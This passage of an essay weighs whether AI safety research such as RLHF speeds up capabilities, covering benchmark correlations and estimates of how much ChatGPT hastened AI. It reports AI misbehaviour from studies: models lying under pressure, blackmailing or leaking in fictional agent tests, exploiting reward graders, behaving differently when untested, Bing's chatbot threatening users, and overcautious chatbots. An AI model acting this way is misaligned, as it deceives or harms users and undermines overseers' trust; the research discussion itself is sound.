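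History offers few examples of a technology catching up after an interruption. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where an outside interruption was followed by a rapid return to trend (*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, 2023). The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the war and made little progress until a jet-powered car broke it in 1963. The record then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. A comment on the paper adds the tonnage of the United States navy between the world wars, and perhaps Italy's, but reports no such pattern for the other great powers.

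Heninger was studying bans, though, which differ from a missing fix. He thinks catch-up is rare partly because governments seldom lift bans completely and because investors and skilled people move elsewhere in the meantime. When safety researchers decline to fix a fault, chips and models keep improving, and any company may supply the fix. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman recalls that the World Wide Web spread suddenly because computers and modems were already common. Christiano likewise expects delays from a missing fix to disappear especially fast, since a technique like RLHF is fairly obvious and needs no long preparation.

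Conjecture objects that using up an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner, and that each discovery might be catastrophic. Another commenter wrote that using up an overhang is clearly worthwhile when someone is almost certain to do it anyway and when doing it early doesn't attract investment or ideas that push capabilities further. A fix that makes a product popular can easily fail the second condition.

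The argument also weakens as dangerous AI gets closer, because it trades time now for better time later. Christiano acknowledged in 2023 that faster progress could be significantly harmful if such AI was very near. In the interview with Patel, he estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and he wants the labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

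He has a more intuitive objection to leaving AI bad at doing what people want. He compares it to lobbying against a simpler tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That might suit someone who only wants lower taxes, but it makes the taxes people pay more costly to society. Nielsen's comparison with bombs that go off at random supports the opposite conclusion, because a nuclear weapon does its main harm when it works. The tax analogy fits if the danger is that AI fails to do what people want, but much less well if the danger is what people could do with AI that obeys them.

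### Shared problems, methods and allies

In a December 2022 post, Christiano worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious, and that frustrated users would turn against alignment as a whole. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, replied with a defence of a wider range of work. He didn't dispute Christiano's worry, but he objected to treating protection against extinction as separate from work on present applications.

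Self-driving cars need ways to handle unfamiliar situations, and recommender systems need to distinguish what people want from what they seem to want. Casper could hardly imagine solving such problems without producing tools that would help with more dangerous systems. He made the same case for laws against discriminatory AI, which would establish what counts as harm and how victims can seek redress. The resulting bureaucracy could obstruct the release of risky systems, so this legal work, unlike a technical fix, might slow deployment.

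His other reason was political. Many critics of research on extinction risk care about today's harms and ought to be allies of that research, but some had told him they felt dismissed. One commenter thought allying with them could backfire, because many of the people building AI regard critics of its biases as scolds, and safety researchers may have more influence if they keep their distance from those critics.

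Christiano agreed with most of this but wanted to keep the two aims distinct. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, was studying how to detect when a model produces a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. The two cases it was considering were an AI that gives the answer a person would give instead of the true one, and an AI that behaves differently when it predicts that it isn't being tested. Neither is a pressing problem for self-driving cars, because their engineers can usually find out what was on the road. A reviewer who thought the research was about car safety would find its design odd and might push it in the wrong direction. Other people might support it for reasons that Christiano regarded as "kind of dishonest". He also expected rules for catastrophic risks to look very different from rules against discrimination.

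Casper replied that every misaligned model has inputs that make it do bad things, and that he struggled to think of a tool that would find only the insidious ones. A commenter suggested a lie detector for AI as an example, since it would not help a self-driving car that tries to drive safely and fails. Casper thought the underlying method, which compares a model's internal activity on contrasting inputs, could have other uses. Christiano saw more overlap in adversarial training, where researchers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. The case for shared methods therefore varies by method and needs evidence that a given fix still works on stronger models.

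### How far each argument reaches

The arguments from small share and replaceability apply to almost any work on present-day harms, from fairer classifiers to agents that leave files alone. The overhang argument covers any fix that companies would eventually make, and the tax analogy covers any fix that helps AI do what people want. But these are only reasons to think that Δ, the risk added by lost time in the earlier formula, is small. If the original risk is 10 per cent and Δ is a tenth of a percentage point, a fix has to prevent only about 1 per cent of catastrophes to lower the risk. A fix that prevents none still raises the risk slightly, even if a competitor would soon have made the same one. Shah noted that nobody could use the argument from replaceability to recommend pure capability research, because replaceability is not a reason to do the work.

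Only the arguments from prerequisites, tools and shared methods give technical reasons to think that f, the fraction of catastrophes prevented, is above zero, and they support only work that later methods need. Training Codex to leave a user's edits alone may qualify if it teaches researchers how to make agents respect unstated limits. If it only corrects one fault, it is justified by the work it saves users. Casper's first reason for such work, that present harms matter in themselves, applies to all of it but doesn't address later risk. His hope of winning allies is relevant to later risk only if the work makes people and institutions more careful.

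Christiano similarly denies that improving RLHF automatically counts as alignment research, and wants researchers to show that each project addresses an important failure. He favours work on failures too rare to show up in the training data, on questions whose answers people cannot easily check, and on models that seem to contain information missing from their answers. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* likewise advises governments to support specifically the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse.

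## The case for favouring research that adds more safety than capability

A third group of researchers accepts part of each case. They think some safety work mainly makes AI more capable and some makes later systems safer. They would therefore judge each line of work by how much safety it adds beyond what ordinary progress would bring.

The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed "differential technological development" in a 2002 essay on threats to human survival. He doubted that anyone could block a technology permanently, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons.

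A weapon and a defence against it are usually separate inventions, but a single training run can make an AI model both safer and more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, adapted Bostrom's principle to this situation. They ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and planning.

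Suppose two new models beat an old one on a safety test by the same margin. One is otherwise no more capable than the old model, while the other is better at everything. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the second model's extra ability a capabilities externality. They don't consider it bad in itself, but because it can help or harm, only the first model is clearly an advance in safety.

Improving an AI's capabilities can also make it safer. For example, an agent that better predicts the consequences of its actions is more capable and causes fewer side effects. Work on safety can likewise increase capability. Truthfulness, a common safety goal, combines accuracy, calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right) and honesty (saying what one believes). Since accuracy is already a central aim of the whole field, Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

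### A questionnaire for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on its safety goal and also its effect on some standard test of capability. They add a questionnaire of 15 items. The first eight ask how the work would reduce existential risk, and whether, for instance, it depends on human reliability or would cost a developer too much to adopt. Six more concern the balance:

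- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks?
- Does it advance tasks that capability researchers already study?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness?
- Among people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict skill at the task?
- Does the safety gain accompany, or result from, a gain in capability?

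The last item leaves room for clarifications and doubts.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for several existing papers. One paper introduced a form of adversarial training, in which an image classifier is trained on images altered to fool it. The method easily passes on capability because it makes classifiers less accurate on normal images and takes more computation to train them. For the same reasons, most image classifiers in real use are trained without it. Another paper introduced text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, its researchers made a widely used software library generate text faster, which contributes to capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika left the box for general goals unticked, on the grounds that other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

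That judgement may well be right, but it shows that researchers are assessing their own work. The fourth question is also very broad. Training a coding agent to leave a user's files alone makes it more helpful, so researchers could arguably tick the box for that, as they could for nearly any fix that customers want.

### Measuring the overlap

Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a larger team that tried to replace such judgements with measurements. In *Safetywashing*, that team (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks miss. If they don't, a company can train a larger model, report its better safety scores and present ordinary capability progress as safety research, which is what the title refers to.

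The team first made a table of scores, with one row for each of 26 chat models and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

They then used principal component analysis to reduce each row to a single number, the model's capability score. The score is a weighted sum, w₁b₁ + … + w₁₂b₁₂, where the b's are the model's rescaled results. The weights w₁ to w₁₂ are chosen to make the scores differ as much as possible between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

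Finally, Ren and colleagues arranged each safety benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation is 100 per cent if the models rank in the same order on both measures, and −100 per cent if the order is exactly reversed. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

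| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Ethics | Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Ethics | Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Bias | Questions whose text gives the answer (BBQ, disambiguated) | 76.8% |
| Bias | Questions whose text leaves the answer open (BBQ, ambiguous) | −37.3% |
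| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness | Tricky questions about what a text implies (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Robustness | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Misuse | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

The calibration rows compare models by their accuracy on one exam-style benchmark instead of the general score. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right on a fraction a of questions, its Brier score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a), and lower is better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and states 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but states 80 per cent confidence scores 0.07. The second model scores better because the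 Brier score also rewards accuracy, while calibration error uses only the first term.

Scores on about half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Scores on tests of knowledge, including knowledge of ethics, mostly rose with capability. Scores on tests of behaviour often did not, and more capable models were more inclined to flatter. Chat training alone does not explain the flattery, because the correlation between capability and sycophancy was almost the same in models without that training. Ren and colleagues warn against relying even on the distinction between knowledge and behaviour without measuring, since they found intuition a poor guide.

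The weak correlations are imprecise. If the true correlation were zero, a sample of 26 unrelated models could still produce figures between about −40 and 40 per cent by chance, and the range is probably wider here because many of the models came from the same families. The strong correlations are much more reliable. All the results are dated, however, since the most capable models in the main analysis were versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 from 2024.

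### Where effort adds something

An invented example shows how to use such a correlation. Five models, from the least to the most capable, take two safety tests.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers factual questions correctly | 40% | 55% | 52% | 70% | 81% |
| Stays honest under pressure | 62% | 48% | 57% | 66% | 53% |

For n models, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on the test. On the factual test, only models 2 and 3 swap ranks, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90 per cent. On the honesty test, Σd² is 20 and the correlation is zero.

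Suppose a new model appears each year and researchers find a technique that adds eight points to scores on either test. Factual scores already rise by about ten points a year, so the technique brings that gain forward by about ten months. Honesty scores have no upward trend, so waiting would not have produced the same eight points.

If the technique also makes a model more capable, some of its effect is progress that ordinary development would have brought later. A technique that closed half the capability gap between a model and its successor would raise the model's factual score by about five points through capability alone. Of an eight-point gain, only the other three points would count as extra safety.

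*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. Its researchers put models in situations that gave them a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement, then asked them neutral questions to find out what they believed. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3 per cent with accuracy and −59.9 per cent with honesty, so models trained with more computing power tended to lie more. Direct efforts to improve honesty helped. Adjusting the internal activity of one older model, Llama-2-13B, raised its honesty score by 13.1 points, though it still lied in many cases.

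A benchmark's low correlation with capability does not prove that the benchmark is worth improving. Random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero, and Ren and colleagues say that their method does not judge a benchmark's quality. Problems that correlate highly with capability can still cause harm before ordinary progress solves them. If a medical model's errors will take three years to disappear, patients will suffer from them until then.

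### Tests on newer models

Later work supports the broad finding that many safety benchmarks partly measure capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative. These findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

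In recent releases, companies often report accuracy on BBQ, the bias benchmark in the earlier table, as their only measure of bias. But Desai and colleagues found that this score ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or just through poor reasoning.

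How safely agents behave seems to depend less on general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents make unsafe choices, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of overall quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on exam-style knowledge did better on customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60, but were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. Mistral-Large did so in 85 per cent of its decisions and o3-mini in 1 per cent.

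The correlation with blackmail and leaking weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues enlarged the sample from 21 models to 40, though that change could be due to chance. An apparent trade-off between two other safety tests disappeared as the sample grew from seven models to 18. Correlations from a handful of models are therefore weak grounds for choosing a research programme. The more useful finding may be that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who built them. This suggests that developers' choices matter, although Wang and colleagues caution that none of their results shows causation.

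Everyday robustness is the quality most relevant to today's agents. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on office and software tasks, then repeated the tasks with missing information, added irrelevant material or incorrect instructions. More capable models coped only slightly better with these changes. Two DeepSeek models with almost equal capability scores lost 4.4 and 46.6 per cent of their performance on one set of tasks, though their losses on the other set were similar to each other.

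If general progress doesn't reliably improve robustness, robustness research passes this test better than Critch's mark of one out of ten suggests. But with only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so a moderate one could easily have been missed. And Critch's argument was that companies would pay for robustness, which they may do even if greater capability doesn't bring it.

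### Safety research that fed capability

Determining whether a particular piece of safety research made AI more capable requires a history of how researchers used it, because correlations between models cannot show this. RLHF is the best-known example of safety research that may have had this effect, but there are two other candidates.

In 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju and colleagues. A grader that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem will reward faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance. The researchers collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and trained a reward model on them. They had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solution was correct for 78 per cent of problems in a hard test set, compared with 72 per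 cent for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues presented training on individual steps as good for alignment, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, and noted that the safer method also worked better in this case.

The gain in mathematics is therefore well documented, but its importance for later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is not. OpenAI credits several of the same researchers for o1, its first such model, released in 2024. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of reasoning, not whether it had graded individual steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its methods for a rival model, R1, in much more detail in 2025. It had tried grading steps and listed this among its failures, because steps were hard to define and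 hard to check automatically, and the model learned to exploit the grader. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

Step-by-step grading may still have shaped reasoning models indirectly, through the people and skills involved. It also changed what some safety researchers did. "Scalable oversight" is research on supervising systems that humans cannot easily check, but Ren and colleagues complain that people increasingly use the term to mean step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores. They found that scores on two question sets popular in the field had correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 per cent with capability. This supports their view that the field was measuring capability, but does not show how much capability it created.

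The other candidate is interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will come next. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tried to improve state space models, a type of network that needs less computation than the usual transformer to handle long texts but was worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, they tested these networks on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads. The networks did poorly at recalling earlier words and comparing them with later ones, so the team designed a new layer that could do both.

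Here the designers cite the interpretability work, so it clearly influenced the design, though how much is uncertain. Researchers had been using similar recall tasks since the mid-2010s and might have found the weakness without knowing about induction heads. A small model that combined the new layer with two ordinary attention layers predicted text slightly better than a comparable transformer, but that is far from enough to show that interpretability hastened the most capable systems.

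Neither of the middle position's tests works well for interpretability. *Safetywashing* left interpretability out because the field had no established benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it their highest mark for importance. Anyone who filled in their form for the induction heads research before *Hungry Hungry Hippos* appeared would have had little reason to mention state space models.

### What the test can miss

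A correlation across models shows that more capable models tend to score better on a safety test, but not that working on the test makes models more capable. Larger models invent fewer facts, for example, but a researcher who reduces invention in a small model doesn't make it larger. In the earlier formula, a high correlation is a reason to expect a small f, because the improvement was coming anyway, but it isn't evidence about Δ, the risk added by lost time. Of the two measurements, only the one of a method's effect on capability helps estimate Δ, and it covers just one of Δ's causes.

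The correlation may also mislead researchers about which improvements would happen without safety work. The companies with the most computing power can also afford the largest safety teams. If each of them worked hard to make its models truthful, truthfulness would rise with capability across the industry, and the improvement would look like a result of scale alone. If researchers then moved to other problems, the improvement might stop.

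Neither measurement captures earlier deployment. A fix that stops an agent deleting folders counts as pure safety if the agent's capability scores stay the same, even if the fix attracts many new customers. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work will create false confidence and lead to earlier release. They reply that many companies plainly lack credible safety efforts, and that the field should guard against false confidence in the future. This only weakly answers Critch, because his argument does not require anyone to be mistaken about the product's reliability.

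The middle position can favour work that Dai would avoid. More capable models know more about biological weapons, so by the standard of *Safetywashing*, research that removes this knowledge is among the clearest examples of real safety progress. But AI help with building biological weapons is one of Dai's legible problems, so in his view solving it sooner may lead companies to deploy their models sooner. Whether the research is a good choice depends on whether this problem is what is keeping companies from deploying, which no benchmark can show.

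Developers' incentives complicate the advice further. Developers have good reason to fund safety work that also improves their products, so outside researchers add little by doing it too. Safety work that makes products worse attracts few outside commercial funders and may go unused even when it succeeds, as mostly happened with adversarial training for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore also want researchers to reduce the drawbacks of adopting safety features. Developers are then more likely to use them, but they also lose a reason to delay a release.

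Too much caution about advancing capabilities could also hold back safety research. Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study certain long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build them. Christiano, however, estimates that avoiding risky topics does substantial harm by crowding people into the remaining ones. Both positions are judgements, and the evidence that fear of advancing capabilities keeps people from useful work is mostly anecdotal.

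How much safety benefit is lost through caution depends on how strictly researchers avoid capability gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika mainly ask for a better balance between safety and capability, but they suggest that more cautious researchers avoid capability gains altogether. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. One project would add half a percentage point by hastening dangerous AI, but would then cut the resulting risk by a fifth, leaving 8.4 per cent. Another would not affect timing and would prevent 3 per cent of catastrophes, leaving 9.7 per cent. Researchers following the strict rule would choose the second project, although the first would reduce the risk by more than five times as much.

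## How much time did training from human feedback cost?

Both sides cite RLHF more than any other case. Researchers developed it largely for safety reasons, and it was later used to train ChatGPT, the chatbot that drew Google and Microsoft into a race. Estimates of how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive as a result range from a few days to about four months, but they do not all measure the same thing.

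### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Training from human feedback first succeeded with computer games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of these judgements, although it was unclear how to write a formula to reward a backflip.

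The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, noted that people struggle to turn goals such as cleaning a table into a formula, and linked this difficulty to the worry that AI will pursue the wrong goals. They also expected a solution to make reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks. Both the safety case and the commercial case therefore depended on solving this problem from the start.

Dario Amodei, Christiano's manager at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, had persuaded him to use real people's judgements instead of simulated ones. Christiano wanted to move on to language models and hoped to finish in the first half of 2018, but an early prototype was too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and hoped to move from RLHF to debate, started a larger team in 2018.

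The team's first results came a year later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its text to the original model's about 86 per cent of the time.

A language model trained only to maximise a reward model's score drifts into incoherent text that the reward model scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained theirs to maximise r − β ln(π/ρ), where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, ρ is the probability that the original model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points.

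The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text, yet raters preferred the results to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected some raters looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. OpenAI's follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used Reddit posts to repeat the cycle of comparisons, reward model and training. Christiano thought this made the method good enough for products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the team.

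OpenAI's alignment team then applied RLHF to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers written by the models. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

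Ouyang and colleagues said they were looking for methods that would also work on future systems, and described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman AI. But they wrote that it made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. They concluded that alignment was a better investment than a larger model for their customers' tasks, which clearly supports critics who say alignment work has commercial value. RLHF made the models more useful but did not raise their peak capability. It made the model slightly worse on several standard language tests, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in.

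OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which they called the fastest growth they had seen in a consumer internet application. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft announced one for its search engine, Bing, the next day.

### Days or months

In a 2023 essay defending RLHF, published a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano wrote that the technique mattered little to companies' revenue. This baffled Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, because he thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting Google and Microsoft against each other, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

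Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. If ChatGPT, GPT-3, better chips and the existence of OpenAI each had an effect that large, the effects seemed to add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment. He later corrected himself, because when effects are independent, their squares add up rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each shift it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

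The two men came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that he was counting all spending on AI in 2023, including the internal budgets of companies such as Google. He put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano said he would probably accept that. Another commenter thought this total was too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion in total.

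Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 per cent more investment would bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The earlier calculation for extra revenue gives a similar answer. If spending doubles every year, a permanent 2 per cent increase means spending reaches each later level about a week and a half sooner, and a 5 per cent increase means less than four weeks sooner. The effect on AI itself should be smaller, because each extra dollar buys less than the last and money cannot quickly produce more skilled researchers.

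Overall, Christiano thought that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the new money to go much more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does, so he gave each dollar three to five times the weight. Applied to Christiano's one or two weeks, that multiplier gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher still because he also considered that investment attracts more investment, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made the race far worse. He said he was hugely uncertain about how much more a dollar of general AI research counts.

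These figures are for the release of a product. The cost of the research behind it is smaller on either man's view.

| What would have been missing | Christiano's estimate | Habryka's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF, with ChatGPT trained some other way | Little of the above | At least half of the above |
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | None given |

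Christiano added the last figure to his essay much later. He guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent while at OpenAI. 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an effect because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have noticed their mistake at the latest when GPT-4 came out, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have done the same 15 weeks later, then ChatGPT added only about $2.9 billion in all. Habryka gave more weight to chance and to particular products. After the UBS estimate came out, he raised his own estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

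Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race. He thought that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than existing AI labs, and that their involvement would make regulation harder. A commenter replied that big companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors. Neither man's estimate in weeks accounts well for the effect of more competitors, which could raise the risk even if dangerous AI arrived no sooner.

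### Could companies have managed without it?

Habryka thought his disagreement with Christiano probably depended on whether ChatGPT would have done as well with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good example dialogues. Christiano thought supervised training would have had a very similar effect. Habryka expected good examples to be much harder to produce, and to give developers less control over what a chatbot said about controversial subjects.

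InstructGPT offers the best controlled evidence, because Ouyang and colleagues compared it with several alternatives of the same size.

| Alternative | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 unchanged | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate people's answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |

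The formula that turns reward scores into preferences can be reversed, so a preference of 85 per cent corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points and one of 73 per cent to a lead of 1.0. By that measure, imitation alone supplied about 40 per cent of the improvement and RLHF the other 60. The split is rough, partly because the prompted model does better here than in the team's overall ranking, where it came below the imitator. Still, it is hard to reconcile with Christiano's statement that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

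On the other hand, the imitator produced the least toxic text of the three large models the team compared. This counts against the idea that companies needed RLHF to avoid embarrassment, though the imitator may have scored well only because its answers were very short or broken.

A second comparison is between two later OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model answers that reviewers had rated highest, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest improvement. One commenter, who had tried to hold conversations with the older model, found ChatGPT clearly better on its first day. But the public got the new training method and a free, convenient chat page at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from ChatGPT's popularity which mattered more. Text-davinci-002 also depended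 on human ratings, so the comparison tests only the reinforcement learning step.

Bing's chatbot seemed to show how a commercial chatbot would fare without RLHF. In February 2023 the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users, called them liars and insisted that it was in love with one of them. In a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, but had hurriedly trained an early GPT-4 on sample dialogues. Habryka concluded that the best available substitute for RLHF had produced an economically unviable product.

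Gwern inferred this from circumstantial evidence, such as Microsoft's most thorough account of the training, which did not mention RLHF, and later wrote that it had been confirmed. But Sydney differed from ChatGPT in more than its training method. Its prompt included fresh search results, and some users planted web pages for it to find. It also repeated itself a great deal, unlike text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, which Google had built without RLHF by early 2022. This suggests that Microsoft did supervised training badly, and a careful company might have done better.

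Microsoft also did not withdraw the product. Within days it limited conversations to five turns, which stopped most of the strange behaviour, since this usually came late in long exchanges. Sydney is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot without RLHF cannot be sold. It is better evidence for Gwern's point that average scores on ordinary questions do little to predict how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people try to provoke it.

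Habryka also asked whether anyone outside Christiano's circle had set up RLHF. He said only Anthropic had, and many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind also trained a chatbot called Sparrow from human feedback in 2022, but Irving had moved there and worked on it. Habryka thought the long wait for ChatGPT showed that nobody else was about to build it. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which supports his argument. Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would remove a commercial bottleneck.

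Simpler methods that need no separate reward model appeared later, and *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists several. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023 and Meta used for its Llama 3 models a year later. DPO treats β ln(π/ρ), the penalty in the formula above, as the answer's score, and adjusts the model until the answers people prefer score higher than the ones they reject. DPO rearranges the mathematics of RLHF, so probably no one would have found it as early without RLHF. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a judgement of whether each answer is desirable.

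The strongest later support for Christiano comes from models trained only to imitate examples. In 2023 researchers at Meta trained a model called LIMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF. Raters found its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 65 per cent of the time. A company with a strong model and good examples could probably have made a chatbot that people enjoyed using by about the time of GPT-4. It is less clear whether it could have made one that withstood hostile users as well as ChatGPT did, which mattered most to Habryka.

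### What a week is worth

Christiano thinks that speeding up AI by a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risk from AI at the time. But an advance made in 2018 also makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. How much harm this does depends on whether preparation advances as models improve or as time passes.

Suppose an advance in 2018 makes every later model arrive a week early. Researchers then have one week less with the 2018 models and the same time as before with each later generation. If safety research depends mainly on having strong models to study, as Christiano believes, they lose a week of the least useful research. Legislators, courts and security engineers instead lose a week just before dangerous AI arrives, because much of their work takes a fixed number of months however capable the models are. To use invented numbers, if 100 people work on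 safety in 2018 and 2,000 at the end, losing a week in 2018 removes 100 person-weeks of work, and losing one at the end removes 2,000.

The earlier formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the original risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and losing a year of preparation adds either one or four percentage points. RLHF then has to prevent the following share of catastrophes to make up for the lost time.

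| Time lost | If a lost year adds 1 point | If a lost year adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 4 weeks | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 8 weeks | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 16 weeks | 3.0% | 10.9% |

If Christiano's figure for his own work is right, almost any lasting benefit to safety is enough to make up for the lost time. If Habryka's highest figure is right, and we use the higher estimate of the harm from losing time, RLHF has to prevent about one catastrophe in nine. That is a lot to expect from a technique that may not work on systems more capable than the people rating them.

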